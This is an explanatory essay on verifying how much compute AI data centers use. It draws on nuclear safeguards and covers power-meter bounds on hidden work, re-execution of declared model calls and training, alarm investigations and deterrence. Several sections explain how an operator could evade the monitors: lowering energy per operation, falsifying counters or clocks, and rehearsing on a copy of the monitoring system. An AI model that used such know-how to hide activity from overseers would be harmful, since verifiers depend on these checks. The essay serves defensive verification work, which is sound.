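According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, a site that holds separate items, such as sealed fuel elements, should have no difference between its records and its physical inventory. Any difference points to a problem that inspectors should investigate. Where a plant handles powder or liquid, inspectors expect some difference because measurements are imprecise. The glossary puts the normal uncertainty at 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for the storage of waste. Inspectors can count chips individually, like fuel elements, but accounting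 for compute is more like weighing powder, so they should expect some difference between the logs and the measurements.

At a large plant, a small percentage error can hide a large loss. Lyman describes a calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. With measurement errors of 1 percent and one inventory a year, the smallest loss detectable under the 3.3σ rule was 246 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb. The example site has the same difficulty because it is large and the experiments a verifier wants to find are small.

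Explaining a discrepancy doesn't always rule out hidden activity. By 1994, a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kilograms of plutonium. The operator had found powder stuck in its equipment and built a system to measure it there, with an uncertainty of about 15 percent. With that uncertainty, the IAEA could not rule out with 95 percent confidence that someone had removed 8 kilograms, even if all the missing plutonium was in the equipment. Similarly, an AI operator may correctly attribute most of its unexplained chip-hours to crashes, but if the verifier can measure the time lost to crashes only to within 15 percent, the operator could still hide compute within that margin.

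The comparison with nuclear material fails in several respects. Plutonium still exists after an inspection, so inspectors can clean out a pipe and weigh what they find. If nobody measured a chip-hour properly at the time, the verifier can't go back and measure it. Stolen plutonium also has to be carried out past guards and radiation detectors, whereas the results of a hidden experiment may fit in a few megabytes.

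The bell curve is also less reliable for data centers than for nuclear material. Burr and colleagues justify using it because a nuclear material balance combines many separate measurements. At a data center, one stalled job on 3,000 chips can account for most of a month's residue, so large discrepancies may be more common than the bell curve implies. The verifier should check the threshold against the residues from months it has observed.

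The most serious difference is that a data center operator can change how much energy an operation takes, while a plant operator can't change how much a gram of plutonium weighs.

### When the operator chooses the error

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much work an operator could hide from a power meter by taking advantage of this freedom. They define a quantity called β:

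β = largest number of hidden operations that the meter can't rule out ÷ number of operations the machine could perform in the same time

The denominator uses the chip's peak rate in the number format that the operator declared. Because hidden work can use a faster format, β can be greater than 1. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect, so it contains no σ. It also assumes that the declared work took place, which the verifier has to confirm separately. The uncertainty comes from what the operator is free to choose, and waiting longer does not reduce it.

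There are two limits on hidden work. To find the energy limit, the total energy is divided into three parts, each of which the verifier knows only within a range:

energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

An honest operator's work might have used the most energy possible per operation, with the highest overhead. The verifier can't raise an alarm unless the meter shows more than that. If the declared work and the overhead actually used as little energy as possible, the difference is available for hidden work:

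hidden operations ≤ (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Dividing by the machine's capacity gives the limit as a share. Let h be the share of peak capacity that the declared work takes up, and let w be the range of overhead power divided by the peak rate:

energy limit = (h × range of energy per declared operation + w) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

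The more declared work there is, the more energy the operator can claim that it used. But declared work also takes up time on the chip, which leads to the capacity limit:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × peak rate for hidden work ÷ peak rate for declared work

β is the smaller of the two limits. On a fully occupied machine it is zero, since there is no time left for hidden work. On an almost idle machine there is plenty of time but little declared work to explain the energy. The worst case lies in between, where the two limits are equal.

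### What the A100 measurements show

Kimpson and colleagues measured the ranges on Nvidia A100 chips by multiplying large tables of numbers. The number format had by far the largest effect on energy per operation.

| Number format | Peak rate, trillion operations per second | Measured energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 19.5 | Up to 19.5 picojoules |
| 16-bit | 312 | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
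| 8-bit | 624 | 0.79 picojoules and above |

With everything else equal, the format that used the most energy per operation used 13.5 times as much as the one that used the least. Energy per operation varied by a factor of 1.9 depending on the values of the numbers, and by only 4 percent depending on where in memory the chip fetched them from. The memory effect would probably be larger for work limited by memory speed, such as generating replies. The researchers could not control the clock speed on their machine, so they assumed a factor of 1.5 for the effect of voltage.

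The figures in the table include part of the power the chip draws anyway. To find how much energy an additional operation uses, the researchers added different amounts of work to a fixed 10-second period and measured how steeply total energy rose with the amount of work. The 8-bit operations that used the least energy added at least 0.51 picojoules each, and the equivalent 16-bit operations 0.76. Overhead varied by 33 watts between idle states, or 41.2 watts allowing for errors in the chip's energy counter.

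If the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range for declared operations is 1.09 picojoules, w is 0.13 picojoules (41.2 watts divided by 312 trillion operations per second), and hidden 8-bit work can run at twice the declared peak rate. When the declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity, both limits equal 1.16, so the verifier can't use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could do at its declared peak rate. If the verifier also knew that any hidden work used 16-bit numbers, the worst case would fall to 0.66. The verifier could reasonably assume this for the training of a frontier model, where 8-bit arithmetic is not currently practical according to the paper, but not necessarily for every kind of experiment.

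The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic. It uses the value most favorable to the operator for every quantity, and a real program may not be able to achieve all of those values at once. It also uses published peak rates. With the rates the researchers' own programs reached, the figure would be 0.91.

To see how much an operator could hide in practice, the researchers compared pairs of runs with the same declared operations and nearly the same total energy, one with only the declared work and one with extra work. The extra work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the alarm threshold. The declared work used 21.6 percent of capacity, and the formula gives a limit of 0.72 at that level. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is far too high for a power meter to be the only check.

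### How further checks reduce β

Re-execution lets the verifier measure how much energy the declared work takes, instead of allowing for the whole range of possible values. The researchers assumed the result would be within 0.05 picojoules per operation of the true value, which lowers the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34. They found differences of 0.02 to 0.04 picojoules among A100 chips of the same type, which would give a worst case of 0.29 to 0.32. With hardware from a different manufacturer, the error might be 0.2 picojoules and the worst case about 0.54.

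This improvement depends on knowing the clock speed at the site. If the operator could have run the declared work at any speed, the verifier's measurement may not apply, and the worst case stays around 1. The chip could issue a signed report of its clock speed, the facility could hold the speed at a set value, or an antenna beside the rack could measure it from the chip's radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods ready for use.

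The next reduction comes from assuming that hidden work uses more energy per operation. The 0.51-picojoule operations used the least energy of any the chip could perform, but they computed nothing useful. The researchers therefore measured part of a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, processing real text with mostly 8-bit arithmetic. In the two configurations they tried, an operation took at least 2.53 picojoules. If hidden operations take at least that much, the same spare energy allows only a fifth as many, and the worst case falls to 0.071. A verifier can't confirm this assumption with a meter, and other useful programs may use less energy per operation.

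Finally, a chip that is working throughout the period can't be in its coldest idle state. Excluding that state narrows the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and the worst case from 0.071 to 0.059. So the lowest figure in the paper requires all of the following:

- The meter is accurate, the declared work took place, and it used the declared number format.
- The verifier knows the clock speed and where in memory the data were.
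- Re-execution gives the energy per declared operation to within 0.05 picojoules.
- Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the two language-model configurations.
- The chip was never in its coldest idle state.

About 70 percent of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly could reduce the 0.059 to 0.030.

The researchers obtained these results from experiments on single A100 chips, using the chips' own energy counters instead of an external meter. They did not derive a formula for a whole facility, where the operator can also choose how to distribute the declared work among the chips. A meter on the building's power supply would add uncertainty from cooling and power conversion, which would increase β.

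### The example site as an illustration

The example site's declared work uses 27 percent of its peak capacity. The following table applies the A100 figures to the site, treating it as 10,000 independent chips with the A100's proportions between arithmetic energy, overhead and peak rate. The invented chips are about three times as fast as an A100, and nobody has measured β for a real site, so the results show only how the calculation works.

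| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst case for β | β at 27 percent | Hidden operations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 0.84 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Also its energy per operation, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 0.29 | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least 2.53 picojoules per operation | 0.071 | 0.058 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Also that no chip was in its coldest idle state | 0.059 | 0.045 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

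At the first level, the energy test would miss hidden work of roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, three times the declared amount. In the last row, the figure is about 1 × 10^24. Nearly nine-tenths of β in that row comes from overhead, because so little work is declared that uncertainty about its energy adds little. Measuring idle power would therefore help this verifier more than measuring the declared work again.

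In the first row, chip time limits hidden compute more tightly than energy does. If the verifier has confirmed that model calls ran at 30 percent of peak and training at 40 percent, only 1.4 million chip-hours are left over. At 40 percent utilization, those hours could supply 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of what the energy test allows. But busy chips have arithmetic units that the declared work doesn't use, so the verifier also needs to know how much additional work those chips could do without slowing the declared work.

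### Legal thresholds and small experiments

Whether 10^24 hidden operations a month is acceptable depends on the rule the verifier is checking. Several rules are based on training compute, which Scher and Thiergart describe as a rough proxy for risk. US Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how long hidden work at the last level of the energy test would take to reach such totals.

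| Target | Operations | Chip-hours at 40 percent utilization | Time at 1.2 × 10^24 operations per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the rescinded US order | 10^26 | 69 million | 7 years |
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 6.9 million | 9 months |
| Training PaLM, Google's 2022 model | 2.56 × 10^24 | 1.8 million | 2 months |
| One small research experiment | 10^21 | 700 | Less than an hour |

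Even a loose comparison provides useful evidence for a single site and a threshold of 10^26, but the evidence is weaker if an operator can divide a run among sites. Ten sites like this one could together reach 10^25 operations in less than a month without triggering any of their energy tests. The verifier should therefore add up the limits for all of an operator's sites before comparing them with a threshold. A large run of this kind might also be recognizable by the regular rhythm of its power use, which Kimpson and colleagues detected in simulated data in their other paper.

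Proposals for international agreements mostly aim at work on this scale. Two thousand of the example site's chips would be enough for what Baker and colleagues call large-scale use. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in two months. The energy test at its last level could miss about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, so it would be likely to reveal such a project, but only if all the conditions held. At its first level, the test would not be likely to reveal it.

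The same comparison is far too coarse to detect small research experiments. The 1.2 × 10^24 operations in the last row would cover about 1,200 experiments of 10^21 operations every month. Even the statistical test with a σ of 36,000 chip-hours, which assumes an operator who doesn't adapt, leaves room for about 170. To detect one experiment with 95 percent probability from the site's total, the verifier would need a σ of about 210 chip-hours, or 0.003 percent of capacity. No meter or calibration described so far is nearly that precise. Matching each server's counters to the log has a much better chance of detecting a single experiment.

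### Combining chip counts, counters and meters

Several measurements of the same quantity are better than one if their errors are independent. Suppose three methods each give an estimate of hidden compute with the same σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. Averaging the three gives

combined σ = σ × √((1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3)

With a σ of 36,000 chip-hours for each method, the detectable amounts are as follows.

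| Correlation between errors | Combined σ | Hidden chip-hours detected with 95 percent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,000 | 68,000 |
| 0.5 | 29,000 | 97,000 |
| 0.8 | 34,000 | 110,000 |
| 1 | 36,000 | 118,000 |

If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.8, adding the two extra methods lowers the smallest detectable amount of hidden compute by only 7 percent. Such correlations are easy to overlook. For example, a chip's power reading and its total-energy counter should count as one measurement, because they probably use the same resistors. A rack meter and a heat meter in the cooling loop work on different principles, so their instrument errors should be largely independent. Estimates of hidden compute from both meters would still be wrong if the verifier's estimate of the expected energy was wrong.

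A chip count is useful because it sets an upper limit on how much compute an operator could have used, but it doesn't measure how much the chips did. Without the count, the operator could exceed that limit by bringing in more chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calculates compute as a product in which the number of chips is one factor. Independent relative errors in a product combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the error is 5 percent for utilization, 1 percent for active time and 0.1 percent for the number of chips, the result is off by 5.1 percent, and a perfect chip count would not noticeably reduce that error.

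How well the comparison works against an operator who adapts depends on whether one action can mislead several measurements at once. Using less energy per operation makes the power meter less informative, but it doesn't change a correct count of the arithmetic or create more chip time. A trustworthy activity counter would therefore make up for the main weakness of the energy test, and a trustworthy clock reading would make re-execution useful. If the operator can falsify both, the verifier is left with little more than the power meter. Baker and colleagues describe on-chip features, external devices and information from staff as largely independent layers of verification, meaning that defeating one doesn't automatically defeat the others. The verifier needs that kind of independence and also uncorrelated measurement errors, which are a separate property.

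Every comparison subtracts the declared work, so combining measurements can't correct an error in it. If the example site's logs overstated that work by 3 percent, the overstatement would conceal 2.1 × 10^23 operations a month, enough for about 210 small experiments, however many meters the verifier installed.

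## Following up a discrepancy

An alarm means that the measurements and the logs differ by more than expected, but the cause may be as simple as a slow clock. The verifier should therefore start with checks that take little effort and need no confidential data, then move on to re-execution and inspection if something is still unexplained.

The operator must also keep its records long enough to follow up a discrepancy. By the end of a 30-day period, the prompts from the first jobs may already be gone. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a model, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than expense. The verifier could limit the amount stored by picking a random sample of hashes and asking the operator to keep only the matching data.

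### An alarm at the example site

Suppose that 264,000 chip-hours at the example site are unexplained in one month. That is 120,000 more than the expected 144,000, and the alarm threshold is an excess of 59,000. With invented results, the investigation might go like this:

1. Check clocks and calibration. The logs started 15 minutes later than the meters, which explains 3,500 chip-hours. A portable meter shows that five of the 36 panel meters read 2 percent high, which explains another 28,000. The excess falls to 88,500.
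2. Compare the metering levels. The building meter agrees with the sum of the other meters, so the extra energy did reach the racks.
3. Narrow the gap to racks and hours. Counters show 25 eight-chip servers at work for 300 hours while the scheduler listed them as idle. That is 60,000 chip-hours. The other 28,500 don't belong to any particular rack and are within the normal monthly variation.
4. Ask for the missing records. The operator finds debugging jobs that ran outside the normal scheduler and attributes 48,000 chip-hours to them. It has no records for the other 12,000.
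5. Re-execute a random sample of declared work, including these jobs. The reruns suggest that the debugging needed only 40,000 chip-hours, so 20,000 now lack an explanation.
6. Inspect. Inspectors check the 25 servers and their wiring and interview the staff who used them.

After step 5 the excess is 48,500 chip-hours, which is below the alarm threshold. The verifier should still keep the case open, because the threshold allows for errors across the whole site, whereas the 20,000 chip-hours come from activity on known servers at known times. Those 20,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 28 small experiments.

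The times in the following table are rough assumptions.

| Step | What it can rule out | Time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks and calibration | Timing errors and faulty meters | Hours to days | The verifier's own meters and the server clocks |
| Metering levels | An unmetered branch large enough to show | Hours | Readings the verifier already has |
| Racks and hours | An error that affects the whole site equally | A day | Panel readings, counters and the scheduler's log |
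| Missing records | Honest work that the operator logged elsewhere | Days to weeks | Job, repair and billing records |
| Re-execution | Large overstatements of the declared work | Days | Code, data and model weights, in a secure environment |
| Inspection | Swapped chips and hidden wiring | About a week | The building and its staff |

For step 4, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests cluster allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics. A bill paid by an outside customer is better evidence than a file from the operator. Records that appear only after an alarm are weak evidence, because the operator could have written them to explain the discrepancy.

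Nuclear inspections give a rough idea of how much time step 6 might take. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels*, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in 2021 and spent more than 14,600 days in the field, an average of about five days per activity.

The verifier should change the order if evidence might disappear. If the 25 servers are still busy, inspectors should visit them before asking for records.

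Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation, which starts with requests for clarification, moves to a focused investigation, and then to more intrusive checks, such as letting people read the operator's code. In extreme cases the verifier could demand a pause. Each day of a full pause would lose the example site 240,000 chip-hours, twice the original excess.

### Re-executing declared work

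Re-execution tests whether the operator's declared work took place. The operator must commit to its records by sending hashes of the inputs, the outputs and the settings needed to repeat the work. It must do this before it knows which records the verifier will check. The verifier then chooses records at random, and the operator supplies the data that match their hashes.

In Cankaya's network-tap design, the verifier's trusted computer gives the machine that repeats the work only the inputs. A compromised machine therefore can't copy the claimed output. The check can fail in several ways:

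- The operator can't supply data that match the hash. This counts as a failed check, whatever the reason.
- The rerun gives a different output. The settings may be false, the equipment may have a fault, or the operator may have run something else.
- The verifier's and the operator's trusted computers disagree about the result. They release no verdict, and both sides look for the cause.

Checking model calls takes little compute. If 3,000 random calls all pass, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the calls are false. Suppose each call at the example site involves 120,000 tokens, and the verifier has to process all of them because the original cache is gone. The 3,000 reruns would take 1.4 × 10^20 operations, or about 130 chip-hours at 30 percent utilization. Since calls differ in size, the verifier should make each call's chance of selection proportional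 to its compute, so that the 0.1 percent limit applies to compute instead of the number of calls.

The verifier already has the reply, so it also saves time by feeding the prompt and reply through the model together instead of generating the reply one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second.

Training takes more compute to check. The verifier can repeat the steps from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the later checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, each segment of the example site's training job takes 3,000 chip-hours. If a tenth of the segments are false, the verifier would have to repeat 29 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. That would take 87,000 chip-hours, or 1.2 percent of the site's capacity. Closer checkpoints would reduce the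 compute needed for each rerun but take up more storage. A random sample can miss a false record that affects only a few segments, so Baker and colleagues also recommend testing every segment in ways that need little compute, such as checking that the model has memorized its most recent training data.

Cryptographic proofs could replace reruns, but they are slow. One pass over 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters takes less than a second, but Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove such a pass.

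### Why reruns rarely match exactly, and how to fix that

Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and gave 80 different answers.

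Their method allows for such differences. The operator and the verifier use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The verifier predicts each token and scores how far the operator's token is from its prediction. It then compares the average score over many tokens with that of honest runs on trusted hardware. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished almost perfectly between the declared model and a version compressed to 4-bit numbers, which needs less memory and can be cheaper to run.

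A wider tolerance wrongly flags fewer honest operators but makes small changes harder to detect. When researchers accepted results from both A100 and H200 chips for one model, a slight change in how randomly the model chose its words became harder to detect. The verifier's software must also closely match the operator's. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of a program that skips the random draw when only one token is possible. If the verifier's program draws anyway, its later random numbers no longer match the operator's.

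Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the tolerance is usually unnecessary. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the chip model, software, number format, division of the AI model among chips and batch size stayed the same. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so it is the only extra number the operator has to record for each pass through the AI model. The exception was some software for compressed models, which adds numbers in an order that depends on chance. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the verifier doesn't need identical hardware. The program is a proof of concept and not yet fast.

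Even exact re-execution confirms only declared work, because the verifier draws its sample from the declarations. If the example site declared all its agents' calls truthfully and also ran a hidden experiment on other chips, every rerun would pass. A matching output also doesn't prove that the job needed all the compute the operator claimed. The operator could have added unnecessary operations to the code, which Baker and colleagues consider the hardest kind of exaggeration to detect.

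As a partial exception, an undeclared request that shared a batch with declared ones would change the batch size and perhaps the rounding. In Cankaya's tests, changing the batch size usually changed the rounding when the model was writing a reply, but made no difference when it was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The rounding would therefore not reveal undeclared requests while the model was reading the long prompts of coding agents.

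### Fault or evasion

The next difficulty is working out what caused a mismatch, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, the checking software can handle an unusual case incorrectly, or the operator can be hiding something. Checks deter violations less if the operator can plausibly blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement won't last if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation.

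*Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution* states that most anomalies in nuclear inspections are innocent. A separate process determines what each one means. Kimpson similarly recommends treating alarms from his current monitor as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

Suppose a verifier monitors 100 sites like the example site, and the operator of one hides enough work to have a 95 percent chance of triggering an alarm each month. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the 99 honest sites produce about five alarms a month and the dishonest one about one. If the verifier treated every alarm as a violation, it would accuse about five honest operators a month. But if it accepted a convenient excuse for four out of five alarms, its chance of pursuing the dishonest site in a given month would fall from 95 to 19 percent.

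A good explanation has consequences that the verifier can check. If a server's clock is wrong, all its jobs should be off by the same amount. If a rerun fails once and then succeeds, the fault was probably in the first rerun, but if it fails every time, the original output or the declared settings were wrong. Random hardware errors should also be rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found rates of at most 1 and 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. Even if each of the example site's chips contained ten such devices, the higher rate would mean only about two errors a month.

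The parties should agree in advance how many unexplained faults are acceptable. Cankaya proposes such a limit for the checking equipment, because a device's failures could be a deliberate way of leaking information to the verifier. The verifier could set a similar limit for the operator's excuses and keep a running total, since ten small gaps blamed on the same kind of fault deserve more attention than one. Cankaya wants the procedure to determine whether a discrepancy was a technical error or intentional, but leaves open what the investigation should involve, partly because that is a political question.

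### Deterrence by repeated checks

The verifier doesn't have to catch every violation if the operator is afraid of getting caught. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied this situation for parties that compute something together without trusting one another. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They define a deterrence factor, ε, as the minimum chance of detecting an attempt to cheat. The chance is measured per attempt because a party that cheats 1 percent of the time can be detected at most 1 percent of the time overall.

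They also require that honest parties never face an accusation. An alarm alone can't meet this standard, so only a violation that the investigation confirms should count as detection. For a data center, Cankaya gives a simple condition for deterrence:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose the operator hides 36,000 chip-hours every month, which triggers an alarm 26 percent of the time, and the investigation confirms half of these alarms. The monthly chance of detection, d, is then 13 percent. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one detection in m months is

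1 − (1 − d)^m

| | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one alarm | 26% | 84% | 97% |
| At least one confirmed violation, if months are independent | 13% | 57% | 81% |
| At least one confirmed violation, if there is an even chance that the checks never work against this operator | 13% | 42% | 49% |
| At least one false alarm at an honest site | 5% | 26% | 46% |

Independence matters because a weakness that hides work in January may also hide it in February. The third row assumes a 50 percent chance that such a weakness exists and a 26 percent monthly chance of confirmation if it doesn't. The chance of confirmation after one month is the same, but more months can never raise it above 50 percent. Cankaya warns that an operator can also rehearse on a copy of the monitoring system and cheat only if the rehearsal succeeds.

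If a year of hidden work is worth $10 million to the operator and getting caught costs $15 million, the expected penalty is $12 million when the months are independent and $7 million in the third row. Only the $12 million penalty would deter the operator, because it exceeds the value of the hidden work.

Small experiments are hard to deter by checking a site's monthly total. One experiment of 700 chip-hours raises the chance of an alarm only from 5.0 to 5.2 percent, so deterring it depends on checks of individual servers.

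### Testing the system with known workloads

If a month passes without discrepancies, the verifier can't tell whether the site is honest or the monitoring has failed. It can test the monitoring by running unlogged work of its own. At the example site, one of the verifier's teams could run 20 experiments of 700 chip-hours each without log entries, at random times and on random servers. A second team, which doesn't know the schedule, would try to find them. If it found all 20, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that the detection rate for similar jobs is at least 86 percent. The test would use 14,000 chip-hours, or 0.2 percent of a month's capacity. As few of the operator's staff as possible should know about it.

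Some of the test jobs should be disguised, because Kimpson's monitor could flag ordinary training and still miss a hidden run. The verifier should also test with permitted work that it left out of the calibration, and with deliberate faults. It could set a server's clock wrong, interrupt a job or disconnect a meter, then see whether the investigators identify the cause. These tests would show which false alarms are common and how long each step takes.

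### Prototypes in late 2026

The published prototypes cover separate parts of the procedure. Karvonen and colleagues released software for checking model calls and tried it on commercial providers of a small Llama model, but they checked only the replies, not the providers' total compute. Kimpson tested his monitor on a single H200, and Cankaya tested exact re-execution on rented chips. Cankaya also describes an AI inspector by Hausenloy and Li, which uses Anthropic's Claude to read power, activity and temperature data and judge whether a chip was training a model.

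None of these projects ran the whole procedure, from the chip count to the investigation of an alarm, at a working data center. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed pilot programs among the work still needed, and Cankaya's 2026 design hasn't yet been tested in a laboratory. So the false-alarm rate and the cost of an investigation at a real site are still unknown.
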